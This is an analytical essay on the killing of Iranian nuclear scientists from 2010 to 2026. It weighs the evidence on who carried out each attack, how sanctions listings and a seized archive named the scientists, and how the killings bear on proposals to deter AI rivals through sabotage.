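# The killing of Iranian nuclear scientists, and whether AI deterrence would bring similar coercion of researchers

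## Iran's nuclear programme and the killings of its scientists, 2010 to 2026

Between January 2010 and November 2020, assassins killed five Iranians whom Western governments or Iranian officials linked to the country's nuclear programme. Iran blamed Israel, which neither confirmed nor denied responsibility. But on 14 June 2025, the second day of a war between the two countries, the Israeli military named nine nuclear scientists and said its aircraft had killed them. More scientists died later in that war and in the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026.

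Some writers on AI policy want states to deter a rival's bid for dominance in artificial intelligence by threatening to sabotage its projects, an approach they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The killings of Iran's nuclear scientists are relevant to this proposal because it is unclear whether such threats would be limited to data centres or extend to the people who work in them. Iran is the recent case in which a state targeted the people working on a programme, over more than a decade.

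### What Iran built, and why Israel fears it

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material and a device to set it off. Iran's route to the material is uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, which Iran does by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to a few per cent, while a weapon needs about 90%. Most of the work goes into the early stages of enrichment, so uranium at 60% needs relatively little further work to reach weapons grade. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, that Iran had roughly 440 kilograms at that level.

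Weaponisation is the work of building the explosive device. Engineers have to arrange explosives that compress the uranium core, build a neutron initiator that starts the chain reaction at the right instant, test the parts, and simulate on computers what they cannot test. This takes fewer people and smaller rooms than enrichment, which needs a large industrial plant that satellites can photograph and inspectors can visit. Much of the physics also overlaps with ordinary university work on reactors, radiation and shock waves. Many of the men killed had worked on weaponisation or were accused of it, and nearly all of them held university posts.

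The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks under the Non-Proliferation Treaty that member states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A state can also accept an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency's inspectors wider access than ordinary safeguards do. Inspectors can weigh and sample uranium, but they have a harder time finding out what a physicist has calculated, and Iran refused to let them interview some of the people they most wanted to question.

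Much of the public account of Iran's weapons work comes from Iranian project papers. *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, uses them to reconstruct the careers of scientists who were killed. In the 1990s more than 200 experts from ministries, universities and industry drew up a nuclear roadmap for the country. Four of them, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, Masoud Ali-Mohammadi and Majid Shahriari, went on to lead the Amad Plan, an organised project to build nuclear weapons. Assassins killed three of the four between 2010 and 2020. Abbasi-Davani survived an assassin's bomb in 2010, but an Israeli air strike killed him in 2025.

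The Amad Plan officially ended in 2003 or 2004. Minutes of its technical committee, which met over eight days in August and September 2003, show the members working out how to shrink the project but keep it going, by doing openly the work that could pass for something else and hiding the rest. Ali-Mohammadi argued that neutron research had to be hidden: "Neutron activities are sensitive, and we have no explanation for them." Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, another physicist on the committee, insisted that the number of staff would not fall. Many of the staff ended up in the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND, after its Persian initials), which Fakhrizadeh set up inside the defence ministry and led for years.

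These papers need some care because they come from Israel, a party to the dispute, whose agents took them from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. Iran says that its programme is civilian and that it never sought a bomb, and Ali Khamenei, supreme leader from 1989 until an air strike killed him in 2026, issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. Still, the minutes are detailed and name people whom Iran later honoured as founders of its nuclear industry. The behaviour they record (keeping the staff, documenting everything, finding excuses) is what one would expect if the project's leaders wanted to be able to restart it. The minutes do not show that anyone decided to do so.

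Israel's view of the programme and the killings starts from the Iranian government's hostility to Israel's existence. Iran's leaders have called for the end of the Israeli state for decades, and Iran has long backed armed groups on Israel's borders, Hezbollah in Lebanon and Hamas in Gaza. Jordan and Whitlark note in *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* that successive Israeli prime ministers have made it a strategic goal that Iran should never have the bomb. Israeli officials speak of the danger in absolute terms. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF 2026) opened the second war with a statement that tied two of the seven officials it had just killed to a plan to destroy Israel, though this is one belligerent's description of another. But Abbasi-Davani himself told Iranian television, not long before his death, that Iran could make nuclear weapons, that he would work on them if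 asked, and that Iran would need neither missile nor aircraft to get one into its enemies' countries.

### The attacks of 2007 to 2020

Lists of the killings usually begin in 2010, but some include Ardeshir Hosseinpour, a professor at Shiraz University and an authority on electromagnetism, who died on 15 January 2007. First reports attributed his death to fumes from a faulty gas fire while he slept. Within three weeks Stratfor, a private American intelligence company, attributed it to radiation poisoning and cited sources close to Israeli intelligence for the claim that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had long targeted him. In 2014 his sister said, in an interview arranged by an Iranian opposition group, that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had murdered him because he refused to work on enrichment for weapons. Nothing made public since then establishes whether his death was an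 accident, an Israeli killing or an Iranian one.

The death of Masoud Ali-Mohammadi on 12 January 2010 was clearly murder. A bomb on a parked motorcycle killed him outside his home in northern Tehran as he left for work, and wounded two other people. He was a professor of physics at the University of Tehran who published on quantum field theory and elementary particles, subjects far from bomb engineering. His published work alone does not explain why he was targeted, but the minutes of 2003, if they are authentic, would explain it, because they record him advising the weapons project on what it could and could not do in the open.

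On the morning of 29 November 2010, attackers on motorcycles attached bombs to two cars in Tehran traffic. One bomb killed Majid Shahriari, a nuclear engineer at Shahid Beheshti University who specialised in the movement of neutrons through matter, and injured his wife. The other wounded Abbasi-Davani, who taught at the same university, and his wife. In the late 1990s or early 2000s the two men had led a study of what happens inside a reactor when its power surges out of control. This is a legitimate topic in reactor safety, but the Institute for Science and International Security notes that other countries have also used it as an unclassified starting point for simulating nuclear explosions. Intelligence sources told the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in 2012 that both men had worked on neutron detectors for an initiator test at Parchin, a military site near Tehran. Abbasi-Davani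 recovered, and in 2011 he became head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, the civilian nuclear authority. Abdolhamid Minouchehr, Ahmadreza Zolfaghari and Amir Hossein Feghhi, who had all published papers with Shahriari, died in the Israeli strikes of June 2025.

Early reports were more wrong about Darioush Rezaeinejad than about any other victim. Gunmen on a motorcycle shot him in front of his home on 23 July 2011, when he and his wife had just collected their daughter from kindergarten. His wife was also hit but survived. The first accounts described him as a physics professor called Darioush Rezaei, an expert on neutrons with a link to the nuclear programme. He was in fact a postgraduate student of electrical engineering at K. N. Toosi University of Technology, due to defend his thesis, and also worked at a national security research facility. Some lists still describe him as a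 neutron expert. An Israeli intelligence source told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that the shooting was the first operation under Mossad's new chief, Tamir Pardo. This makes simple mistaken identity less likely, but does not establish what Rezaeinejad's work was.

On 11 January 2012, a day short of two years after Ali-Mohammadi's death, a magnetic bomb attached to Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan's car killed him on his way to work in eastern Tehran. He researched polymer membranes for gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium isotopes, which places him on the enrichment side of the programme. The other three men killed in these two years worked, as far as outsiders know, in physics and electronics.

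The attacks then stopped for almost nine years, and resumed with the killing of Fakhrizadeh, the most senior target. Born in Qom in 1961, he joined the Revolutionary Guards after the 1979 revolution and rose to brigadier general. He taught physics at Imam Hossein University from 1991, which a 2007 CIA assessment described as a cover story. He had run the Physics Research Centre, which planned Iran's first enrichment plant and bought parts for it, and later led the Amad Plan and then SPND. On 27 November 2020 a remotely operated machine gun killed him on a road near Absard, east of Tehran, as he drove with his wife and a convoy of guards.

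Iranian officials gave conflicting accounts of that attack. They first described an explosion and a gunfight with several assailants, and later an unmanned weapon. Ali Shamkhani, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, admitted that Iranian intelligence had predicted an attempt, but said warnings had come so often that this one had no effect. American and Israeli officials called Fakhrizadeh the head of the bomb project, while Iran's government called him a defence scientist and credited him with work on COVID-19 test kits and a vaccine. He may well have done that work, but it doesn't show whether he also worked on a bomb. In November 2021 Abbasi-Davani hinted that his old colleague had worked on a weapons programme in spite of Khamenei's ruling. In February 2016 President Hassan Rouhani had given Fakhrizadeh a medal at a ceremony for people who helped to complete the 2015 nuclear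 agreement, but Iran kept the award secret until after his death.

Totals for the years before 2025 differ, mostly because some include Hosseinpour. Without him, there were five deaths. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025), a Washington think tank that argues for pressure on Iran, counts five killings by Israel between 2007 and 2012 alone, which is possible only if he is included. The Institute for Science and International Security counts six for the whole period, presumably also including him. Jordan and Whitlark give ten since 2007 without naming them. No widely known published list of victims supports a figure that high, so five confirmed assassinations and one unexplained death is the safer count.

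### The evidence on who did it

In January 2011 Iran announced that it had arrested ten Iranians who had worked with Mossad to kill Ali-Mohammadi. State television broadcast a confession by one of them, Majid Jamali Fashi, who described training in Tel Aviv and instructions from Mossad. Iran executed him in May 2012. A televised confession from a prisoner facing death is weak evidence, but Western intelligence officials later told journalists that this one was genuine.

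The case of Maziyar Ebrahimi shows why the outside confirmation matters. Iranian media presented him as another of the killers and even reported a code name for him. The authorities later cleared him, and he told the BBC that interrogators had tortured him until he confessed to being a spy. Iranian news agencies also published statements made under interrogation by people convicted of the attacks on Shahriari and Ahmadi Roshan. Those statements contain a lot of circumstantial detail, but Ebrahimi's confession presumably did too. They should count for very little unless evidence from outside Iranian interrogations corroborates them.

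Officials outside Iran provide better evidence. Western intelligence services and American officials reportedly confirmed that Israel was involved in the killings, and Western intelligence sources described Ahmadi Roshan as a victim of Mossad. All of these people spoke anonymously and may have had their own motives. But their accounts agree with one another and with that of the Israeli source who talked to *Der Spiegel*, and few other governments had both the desire and the ability to kill the scientists.

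Israel did not admit to these killings. Moshe Ya'alon, then defence minister, said only that Israel preferred sanctions but in the end had to be able to defend itself. Yossi Cohen, who led Mossad when Fakhrizadeh was killed, came closest to an admission in a television interview in June 2021, after leaving office.

Hillary Clinton, as secretary of state, categorically denied any American part in the killings, and her spokeswoman rejected the charge when the speaker of Iran's parliament accused Washington and Israel of killing Rezaeinejad. Analysts found the denial plausible, since American intelligence reportedly had few agents inside Iran. Iranian officials at various times also accused Britain, and suspicion fell on Iranian opposition groups. More than one of these parties could have been involved, because whoever planned the attacks needed people on the ground. Iran's intelligence minister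 said after Fakhrizadeh's death that a member of the Iranian armed forces had helped prepare the killing.

The public evidence makes Israeli responsibility for the five assassinations very likely, and it is strongest for Fakhrizadeh. A court would want more evidence, but historians of covert action seldom have it. The events of 2025 also made the older denials seem less relevant.

### The halt of 2013

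US pressure may explain the long gap between the killings of Ahmadi Roshan and Fakhrizadeh. According to press accounts from August 2015, Israel ended the assassination campaign in 2013 because the United States, which was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear work, pressed it to. Those talks led to an interim agreement in 2013 and a full agreement in 2015, under which Iran accepted restrictions on enrichment in return for sanctions relief.

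The story is believable, but there is little evidence for it. The last killing before the pause was in January 2012, so the assassins had already been inactive for about a year when the decision was reportedly made. By then Iran had arrested part of at least one network, and its scientists had better protection. Either could have stopped the attacks without American pressure. The timing of the resumption gives the account more weight. Israel had looked for a way to kill Fakhrizadeh for years, and its effort reportedly revived after Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018. So the killings paused while one American government was seeking or keeping a deal, and resumed after another had dropped it. This is only one pause and one resumption, but it is also the only period since 2010 in which diplomacy seems to have protected the scientists.

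### June 2025: nine names in one announcement

By the spring of 2025 the agreement had collapsed and Iran was enriching uranium to 60%. Talks between Tehran and the second Trump administration had not produced a new one. In June the IAEA's board of governors declared Iran in breach of its non-proliferation obligations, and Iran responded by announcing plans for more advanced centrifuges and a third enrichment site. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the Twelve-Day War lasted until 24 June.

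The opening wave of strikes targeted scientists along with generals, air defences and nuclear plants. The next day the IDF (2025) listed nine "senior scientists and experts" with each man's field, and said they were killed because they were centres of knowledge with decades of experience in developing nuclear weapons. It also published a photograph of Tehranchi at what it called a nuclear experiment, and the video of Abbasi-Davani's boast from the previous month. Israel had never before publicly justified killing Iranian scientists, since it had never acknowledged doing so.

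Jordan and Whitlark, political scientists who have collected nearly 100 cases since 1944 of states capturing, threatening, injuring or killing scientists to stop weapons programmes, judged the change a break with past practice. States had usually targeted individuals in secret, using cheap means such as gunmen and car bombs. Israel now killed a group at once, claimed the killings within a day and also bombed the facilities where such people worked. Part of this openness arguably came with the method, because a coordinated air raid on a capital cannot pass for anybody's work as a car bomb can. But Israel also chose to publish names, though it did not have to.

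By the end of the war the military's list had grown to 11 scientists, with an average age of 60. The table shows who they were and what ties them to weapons work.

| Name | Born | Position | Alleged weapons work | Basis for the allegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani | 1958 | Former head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran | Neutron initiator; choice of a test site | Amad papers |
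| Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi | 1965 | President, Islamic Azad University | Diagnostics for tests of components | Amad papers; US government |
| Ali Bakouei Katirimi | 1966 | Tarbiat Modares University | Explosives | Unnamed officials, through FDD |
| Abdolhamid Minouchehr | 1962 | Head of nuclear engineering, Shahid Beheshti University | Calculations of explosive yield | Unnamed officials, through FDD |
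| Ahmadreza Zolfaghari | 1955 | Dean of nuclear engineering, Shahid Beheshti University | Calculations of explosive yield | Unnamed officials, through FDD |
| Amir Hossein Feghhi | 1978 | Shahid Beheshti University; deputy head of the Atomic Energy Organization | Calculations of explosive yield | Unnamed officials, through FDD |
| Mansour Asgari | 1958 | Imam Hossein University | Explosives and detonators | Amad papers; US government |
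| Akbar Motalebizadeh | 1963 | Shahid Beheshti University | Explosives | Amad papers; US government |
| Saeed Borji | 1958 | Malek Ashtar University of Technology | Explosive testing | Amad papers; US government |
| Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber | 1974 | Head of an SPND group | Analysis of an initiator test; explosives | Intelligence sources in the press; US government |
| Asghar Hashemitabar | 1974 | Researcher in an SPND group | Measurement of detonations | Press reports; US government |

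The Institute for Science and International Security identified nine of the 11 as former Amad staff and connected all of them with SPND. The right-hand column matters more than these totals. Project papers place five of the men at meetings or name their tasks. For four others, all university teachers with long lists of open publications, the specific accusation comes from unnamed Western officials who spoke to FDD and had an interest in presenting the strikes as well aimed. Feghhi is the hardest of the four to assess. The officials place him in Amad's small group of computation experts, but he was at most 26 when the project officially closed, and he received his doctorate in 2008. A gifted student could have done the work. In public, he was an academic nuclear engineer who became a senior civil official.

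The strikes also killed people who were not on the list. Abbasi-Davani died in the building where Tehranchi lived, and many of the scientists' relatives died with them. Israel seems to have pursued Seddighi Saber throughout the war. According to Iranian media, a strike on his father-in-law's house on 13 June killed his 17-year-old son. Seddighi Saber died on 24 June, in one of the last attacks before the ceasefire took hold. A deputy governor said that strike killed nine people, injured 33 and destroyed four homes, according to figures collected by Airwars, a group that records civilian harm.

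The number of scientists killed in the twelve days depends on who is counted as a nuclear scientist. The Israeli military first named nine. *Izrael*, a report in the Bosnian newspaper Avaz, gives the military's closing count as 11 scientists and more than 30 senior security officials. The two added scientists were Seddighi Saber and Hashemitabar. Reuters reported at least 14 scientists killed within days of the first strikes, and TRT World's *Who are the top Iranian military officials and nuclear scientists killed* gives that figure alongside the military's nine. Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, also told the Associated Press after the ceasefire that at least 14 had been killed, according to Avaz.

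The highest careful count is 19. The Institute for Science and International Security reached it by taking the military's 11 and adding eight people whom Iranian media had reported among the dead. It could find no link between any of the eight and Amad or SPND, though it had little information about them. They include an antenna specialist, a chemical engineer, a nuclear scientist whose papers touch on centrifuge plants, and the wife of one of the 11. Another, a specialist in AI, may have died only because a building opposite his home exploded.

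The figures do not contradict one another, because they count different groups. Israel says it deliberately killed 11 men. The Iranian press mourned about 19 people as scientists, whatever their work and whether or not they were the intended targets. The ambassador's count of 14 probably includes a few of the less well-documented cases, but that is a guess because he gave no list of names. Differences in spelling add to the confusion. The military's first announcement names an "Amir Hassan Fakhahi" among the physicists, while the later list has Seyed Amir Hossein Feghhi, who is evidently the same man. Some published lists include both names and so count him twice.

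Zarka also told the Associated Press that the new deaths, together with the earlier killings, should warn anyone whom Iran asked to join a future weapons programme. He did not say that Israel had carried out the earlier killings, but his remark suggests that it had, since a government with no part in those five murders would have little reason to want credit for their deterrent effect.

### The war of 2026

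The second war began on 28 February 2026. Trump justified it by claiming that Iran posed an imminent nuclear threat. Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026) observes that this claim was awkward because Washington had spent months calling Iran's key nuclear sites "obliterated". Khamenei died in the first hour, in a strike on a meeting of senior officials, according to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026). The same day, the IDF announced that it had also killed Hossein Jabal Amelian, chairman of SPND, Reza Mozaffari-Nia, a former chairman, and the defence minister, who oversaw SPND. The IDF now listed administrators of weapons research alongside Revolutionary Guards commanders, without giving a separate justification for killing them.

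Strikes on scientists continued through March. The Jerusalem Post reported that on the 3rd the Israeli military hit Min-Zadai, a partly underground complex in Tehran, which the military described as a nuclear headquarters where scientists were developing components for a weapon. On the 12th Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said that strikes had killed a senior nuclear scientist and targeted several more. Later that month he said that Israel had "eliminated two more" within days, but did not name them. Defense Mirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026) reported this statement together with an offer of talks. The outlet's list of recent victims includes Seddighi Saber, who had died nine months earlier, which suggests that reports of who had been killed were imprecise.

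Hossein Zaki Dizaji, a nuclear engineer and professor at Imam Hossein University, died in an air strike on Tehran on 25 March 2026. Three days later a strike on Borujerd, in western Iran, killed Ali Fouladvand, SPND's head of research, and members of his family. He had escaped an attack in June 2025 that killed his wife. Iran International, an opposition broadcaster based in London, noted in *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026) that Iranian media called him an ordinary citizen. Ynet's *IDF strikes infrastructure in Iran; reports* took the news from Iran International, so it is not independent confirmation. The basic account is still credible, because media inside Iran first reported the death and had no interest in publicising it.

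On 9 July 2026 Netanyahu said Israel had killed 20 Iranian nuclear experts over the past year, in a speech to air force graduates that Yicai's *以总理称杀死伊朗20名核专家* (2026) summarised from Chinese state television. If his year starts with the Twelve-Day War, the military's count of 11 leaves nine for 2026. Public reports name five: Jabal Amelian, Mozaffari-Nia, Zaki Dizaji, Fouladvand and Saeed Shamghadri, a professor at Iran University of Science and Technology. Shamghadri's name is the least certain, because it comes from Patrika's *इजराइल के भीषण हमले में ईरान के टॉप परमाणु वैज्ञानिक* (2026), a Hindi-language report that relays other accounts without identifying them. The unnamed scientists in Netanyahu's March statements could add up to three, if none of them is already among the five. That is still one short of 20, and he may have started from the ambassador's count of 14 instead. Because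 20 is a politician's round figure, it is best attributed to him.

The position of the United States had changed as much as Israel's. In 2011 its diplomats quickly denied any involvement in one shooting, but by 2026 its aircraft were flying in the same campaign as Israel's. The IDF said it had carried out the killings of 28 February itself, and described the wider operation as a joint one with the American military.

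The war has not fully ended. A ceasefire took hold in April, and in mid-June the United States and Iran announced a memorandum of understanding, but it soon broke down over the Strait of Hormuz, a route for about a fifth of the world's oil. The United States has since blockaded Iranian ports, and its navy escorts tankers through the strait, while Iran demands that ships coordinate their passage with its forces. On 1 December Qatar was still trying to restart talks between the two countries, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). The previous week Israel's defence minister had accused Iran of developing chemical weapons, and Iran's foreign minister had accused Israel of trying to drag the United States back into the fighting.

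Western officials believe that much of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% is deep inside a mountain near the Natanz enrichment plant. In mid-November, Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) reported that Iran refuses to readmit inspectors while the war continues. A few days later, CBS News reported that the United States and Israel were considering a new offensive, according to JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026).

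## How scientists came to be publicly named

Most of the 11 scientists on the Israeli military's June 2025 list had been named in foreign sanctions documents before they died, and nearly all taught at universities and published under their own names. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani complained as early as 2011 that such documents had helped the assassins. Whether he was right depends on where the names came from and whether Israel already had them when they became public.

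### Sanctions lists

A listing is the public naming of a person in a sanctions measure, which usually freezes the person's assets or restricts their travel and trade. The name is public so that banks and border officers can act on it. The UN Security Council first imposed financial and travel sanctions over Iran's nuclear work in Resolution 1737 of 2006. According to a summary by the Council of the European Union, Resolution 1747 of March 2007 extended them to more people.

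Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Abbasi-Davani were among the additions. The blog post *institutions and individuals sanctioned* (Uskowi on Iran, 2007) reproduced the short descriptions given with the names. According to Fakhrizadeh's entry, the IAEA had asked to interview him. Abbasi-Davani was a senior defence ministry scientist with links to the Institute of Applied Physics, a cover for weapons work. A month later, the European Commission (2007) put him on the EU's own list and added that he worked closely with Fakhrizadeh.

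According to Iran Watch's *Fereidoun Abbasi-Davani*, an entry on a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, the UN took him off its sanctions list in October 2023, when the sanctions expired. It relisted him on 28 September 2025, when it reimposed them, although an Israeli strike had killed him three months earlier.

The United States added Fakhrizadeh to its own sanctions lists in July 2008 and Abbasi-Davani in December 2012, under an executive order against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. On 22 March 2019 it listed 14 people and 17 organisations, all with ties to SPND. The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranians Linked to Nuclear Program* reprints the official announcements, which describe each person's work in a sentence or two. Mansour Asgari, for example, had overseen projects on explosives and detonators. OFAC (2025), the Treasury's sanctions office, also published Asgari's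 date and place of birth and his passport number, but gave his address only as "Iran".

American officials wanted people to notice the names. *Senior Administration Officials on Iran* (2019), the State Department's transcript of that day's press briefing, quotes one official as saying that the listings would make the scientists "radioactive internationally". Another said the message was really for other scientists who might consider working for SPND. When a reporter asked how the listed people could get off the list if the weapons work had in fact stopped, the first official would say only that the bar was very high.

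The Commerce Department added ten more scientists in two rounds in 2020, this time to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the people on it. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo's *Constraining Iranian Nuclear Scientists* (2020) announced the first five with their dates and places of birth. It lists one of them, Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, as born in 1956, but the Institute for Science and International Security gives 1965, so someone probably swapped two digits.

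### The archive

The State Department said that the archive Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018 had revealed the names of some of the people it listed in March 2019. FDD (2020) judged that the archive had probably informed the March 2020 listings as well. Israel therefore had these names a year or two before Washington published them.

The Institute for Science and International Security shows that the archive also linked named people to specific work. Asgari attended a meeting in 2000 of the committee that oversaw the weapon's design. Akbar Motalebizadeh and Saeed Borji attended one on 30 August 2003, in the offices of the group that was supposed to build it. A photograph shows Tehranchi at the Parchin military site during a test of a flash X-ray machine, which engineers used to film explosive tests. These records are much better evidence than a job title, and far more than any sanctions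 notice contained.

Benjamin Netanyahu presented the archive in 2018 and publicly named Fakhrizadeh. Fakhrizadeh's name was already public because he had been on the UN list for 11 years, but the presentation made him famous. Netanyahu also made a newer claim, that SPND was still carrying out illegal weapons work. When a reporter asked at the March 2019 briefing whether the United States agreed, the official answered more cautiously that SPND seemed to keep its people busy with work that had civilian or conventional uses, so that their skills would be available if the government ever wanted a bomb.

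### University posts and papers

Ten of the 11 men held university posts, a result of Iran's 2003 decision to do openly any weapons work that could pass for something else. To look like ordinary academics, the scientists had to publish like them. Abbasi-Davani wrote more than 40 articles and won a national prize for professors in 2007, the year the UN put him on its sanctions list. Tehranchi published 98 articles.

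Scientific papers can reveal who works with whom, and where. In 2009 Motalebizadeh and Borji published a joint article on making tiny diamonds with explosives. The Institute traces that research to work at Parchin with Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons expert who lived in Iran from 1996 to 2002. In 2006, while a doctoral student, Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber published a study of explosions inside a closed chamber under the auspices of an explosives centre that belonged to the Amad Plan's successor organisation. Administrative documents could be just as revealing. Iran Redline, which the Institute cites, obtained a 2016 cooperation agreement between a branch of Islamic Azad University and the Institute of Applied Physics, which had given the same street and telephone number as SPND.

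Published research is poor evidence of intent. Abdolhamid Minouchehr wrote about reactor control and radiation damage in silicon, and Amir Hossein Feghhi wrote about isotope production and thorium fuel. These are ordinary subjects for civilian nuclear engineers. An intelligence service could use such papers to identify scientists' colleagues and laboratories, but it would need other evidence to decide which of them worked on a bomb, such as informants or the project's own files.

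### How many of the 11 were on a list

At least seven of the 11 were on a sanctions list before Israel killed them. The UN and the EU listed Abbasi-Davani in 2007 and the United States followed in 2012, though the UN had removed him by the time he died. Only the United States listed the other six: Asgari, Motalebizadeh, Borji and Asghar Hashemitabar in March 2019, Tehranchi in March 2020 and Seddighi Saber in May 2025. The Institute says the Treasury listed Tehranchi in 2019, but he is not in that year's announcement, and Iran Watch's *Mehdi Teranchi* (2020) records only the Commerce Department's listing.

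Tahavori (2025), in *IRGC Generals, Nuclear Scientists*, counted four sanctioned scientists among 13 dead. The article appeared on the Iranian exile news site IranWire days after the ceasefire. Tahavori classed Asgari and Motalebizadeh as unsanctioned, although the Treasury had sanctioned both in 2019, and he left out Hashemitabar.

The Institute's biographies record no listing for Minouchehr, Feghhi, Ahmadreza Zolfaghari or Ali Bakouei Katirimi, though an EU, British or Canadian measure might include one of them. Unnamed officials are the source of the allegation that these same four men did weapons work. The day after the first strikes, FDD relayed those officials' account of Minouchehr's position at the defence ministry. Western governments evidently had files on people they had never publicly named.

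Katirimi is easy to miscount because the State Department listed a physicist with nearly the same name in October 2025. Iran Watch warns that this physicist is not the man who died in June. The Institute's biography of Katirimi seems to have merged the two, so the birth year and university post it gives may belong to the other man.

### Did a listing put a scientist in danger?

Between 2019 and 2025, the United States listed Iranian weapons scientists and their associates in five rounds. The table shows each round alongside the deaths that the Israeli military or the press later reported.

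| Date | Listed by | People listed | Later killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Treasury and State Department | 14 | Asgari, Motalebizadeh, Borji, Hashemitabar |
| March 2020 | Commerce Department | 5 | Tehranchi |
| September 2020 | Commerce Department | 5 | None reported |
| May 2025 | State Department | 3 | Seddighi Saber |
| October 2025 | State Department | 5 | Reza Mozaffari-Nia, Ali Fouladvand |

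The first four rounds cover 26 people, counting once a man who appears in two of them. Israel killed six of the 26 in the Twelve-Day War. The other 20 are not on its military's list of those killed, though some may have survived unreported attacks, and Israel has not named everyone it killed in 2026. Being listed therefore did not mean a person was likely to be killed. But the State Department put SPND's staff at up to 1,500, and only four men without a known listing are on the Israeli list. On those rough figures, a listed person was dozens of times more likely to die than an unlisted one.

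That comparison can't settle whether the listing mattered, because anyone choosing SPND's senior weapons experts, whether for sanctions or for an air strike, would end up with many of the same names. The 2019 round also included four managers of SPND front companies. None of them is on the Israeli list, while four specialists in explosives and pulsed power are. Israel seems to have picked by expertise, which it could do without American help.

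Seddighi Saber had been publicly named years before the United States listed him, which weakens what otherwise looks like the best evidence that a listing can lead to a scientist's death. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2025) of 12 May described him as head of an SPND group that worked on explosives. The Twelve-Day War began 32 days later, and he died on its last day. But the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* had named him in April 2012, citing intelligence sources, as the man who analysed a test of the neutron initiator. Ynetnews' *‘Iran’s atomic bomb hope’* reports that the 2018 archive raid exposed documents of his. Israel had also presumably been planning its opening strikes for longer than a month. The timing may mean that both governments were using the same recent intelligence, but nothing public confirms this.

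Fouladvand's case is clearer. Israel tried to kill him in June 2025, so the State Department's listing of him on 1 October cannot have drawn Israel's attention to him. That listing, in a second *Fact Sheet* (2025), identified him as head of SPND's research directorate, and he died in a strike the following March. The same announcement described Mozaffari-Nia as SPND's current director, and he died on the first day of the 2026 war. He had been on the Treasury's list since 2013, and as the head of a sanctioned defence organisation he was never hard to identify.

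Abbasi-Davani and Fakhrizadeh best fit the idea that a sanctions listing exposes people, since both were on the UN list years before anyone attacked them. But some government must already have known about them to propose them for sanctions, and nobody has produced an example of a scientist whom Israel learned about from a sanctions list. A listing can, however, make a killing easier to defend afterwards. The headline on Tahavori's article called the dead "sanctioned Iranian officials", and a reader who learns that a government had already accused a man of weapons work may ask fewer questions about the strike. This could matter to a state that now announces its killings, though it's hard to measure.

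### Abbasi-Davani's accusation

In September 2011, ten months after the bomb that wounded him, Abbasi-Davani spoke as head of Iran's nuclear authority to the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states. Tobey (2020), an American nuclear policy specialist, describes the speech in an essay first published in early 2012. Abbasi-Davani said that UN and EU sanctions documents had included the names and addresses of Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, Majid Shahriari and Darioush Rezaeinejad, the three scientists who had been assassinated by then. He told the agency to "clear its name" of cooperating in the killings and preparing the ground for them. He also asked its director general, Yukiya Amano, and the member states to condemn the killings. The English translation is poor, so it is unclear how much he meant to blame the agency itself.

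Tobey says there is no evidence for the accusation. The Security Council and the EU drew up the sanctions lists, not the IAEA. The claim about addresses looks doubtful too, since neither the EU's 2007 entry for Abbasi-Davani nor the version that the UN Security Council (2025) restored after his death contains an address. Reporters also got Rezaeinejad's name and profession wrong when he died, which would be odd if an official document had already published his details.

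But the agency played some part in the naming. The public description of Fakhrizadeh in 2007 mentioned its request to interview him, so the inspectors' interest in him became part of the case for sanctions against him. In December 2011, three months after the speech, the Associated Press reported, citing diplomats, that Iran had told the IAEA that Hashemitabar worked in the country's nuclear programme but had ruled out any questioning of him. Such exchanges between governments and inspectors are normally confidential. The Associated Press named him again in May 2012, as an expert in measuring detonations.

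This means that a name Iran had given the agency could reach the newspapers through diplomats, and Iranian officials could reasonably worry about who else was hearing it. But this is not evidence that inspectors passed names to assassins. Hashemitabar lived another 13 years, and by the time Israel killed him the United States had listed him as well.

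## What the killings did to the programme

Meir Dagan, who led Mossad from 2002 until early 2011, had orders from Prime Minister Ariel Sharon to disrupt Iran's nuclear weapons project. He thought killing the key scientists was the hardest way to do this and the most effective. He expected the deaths to damage morale as well as the work, and he doubted that many people could have replaced Napoleon, Roosevelt or Churchill. *Assassination or War?*, an article in the Indian magazine *Open*, recounts this reasoning from *Rise and Kill First* (2018), a history of Israeli assassinations by the journalist Ronen Bergman. According to Bergman, Mossad picked 15 targets and killed six, which is more than the public record supports.

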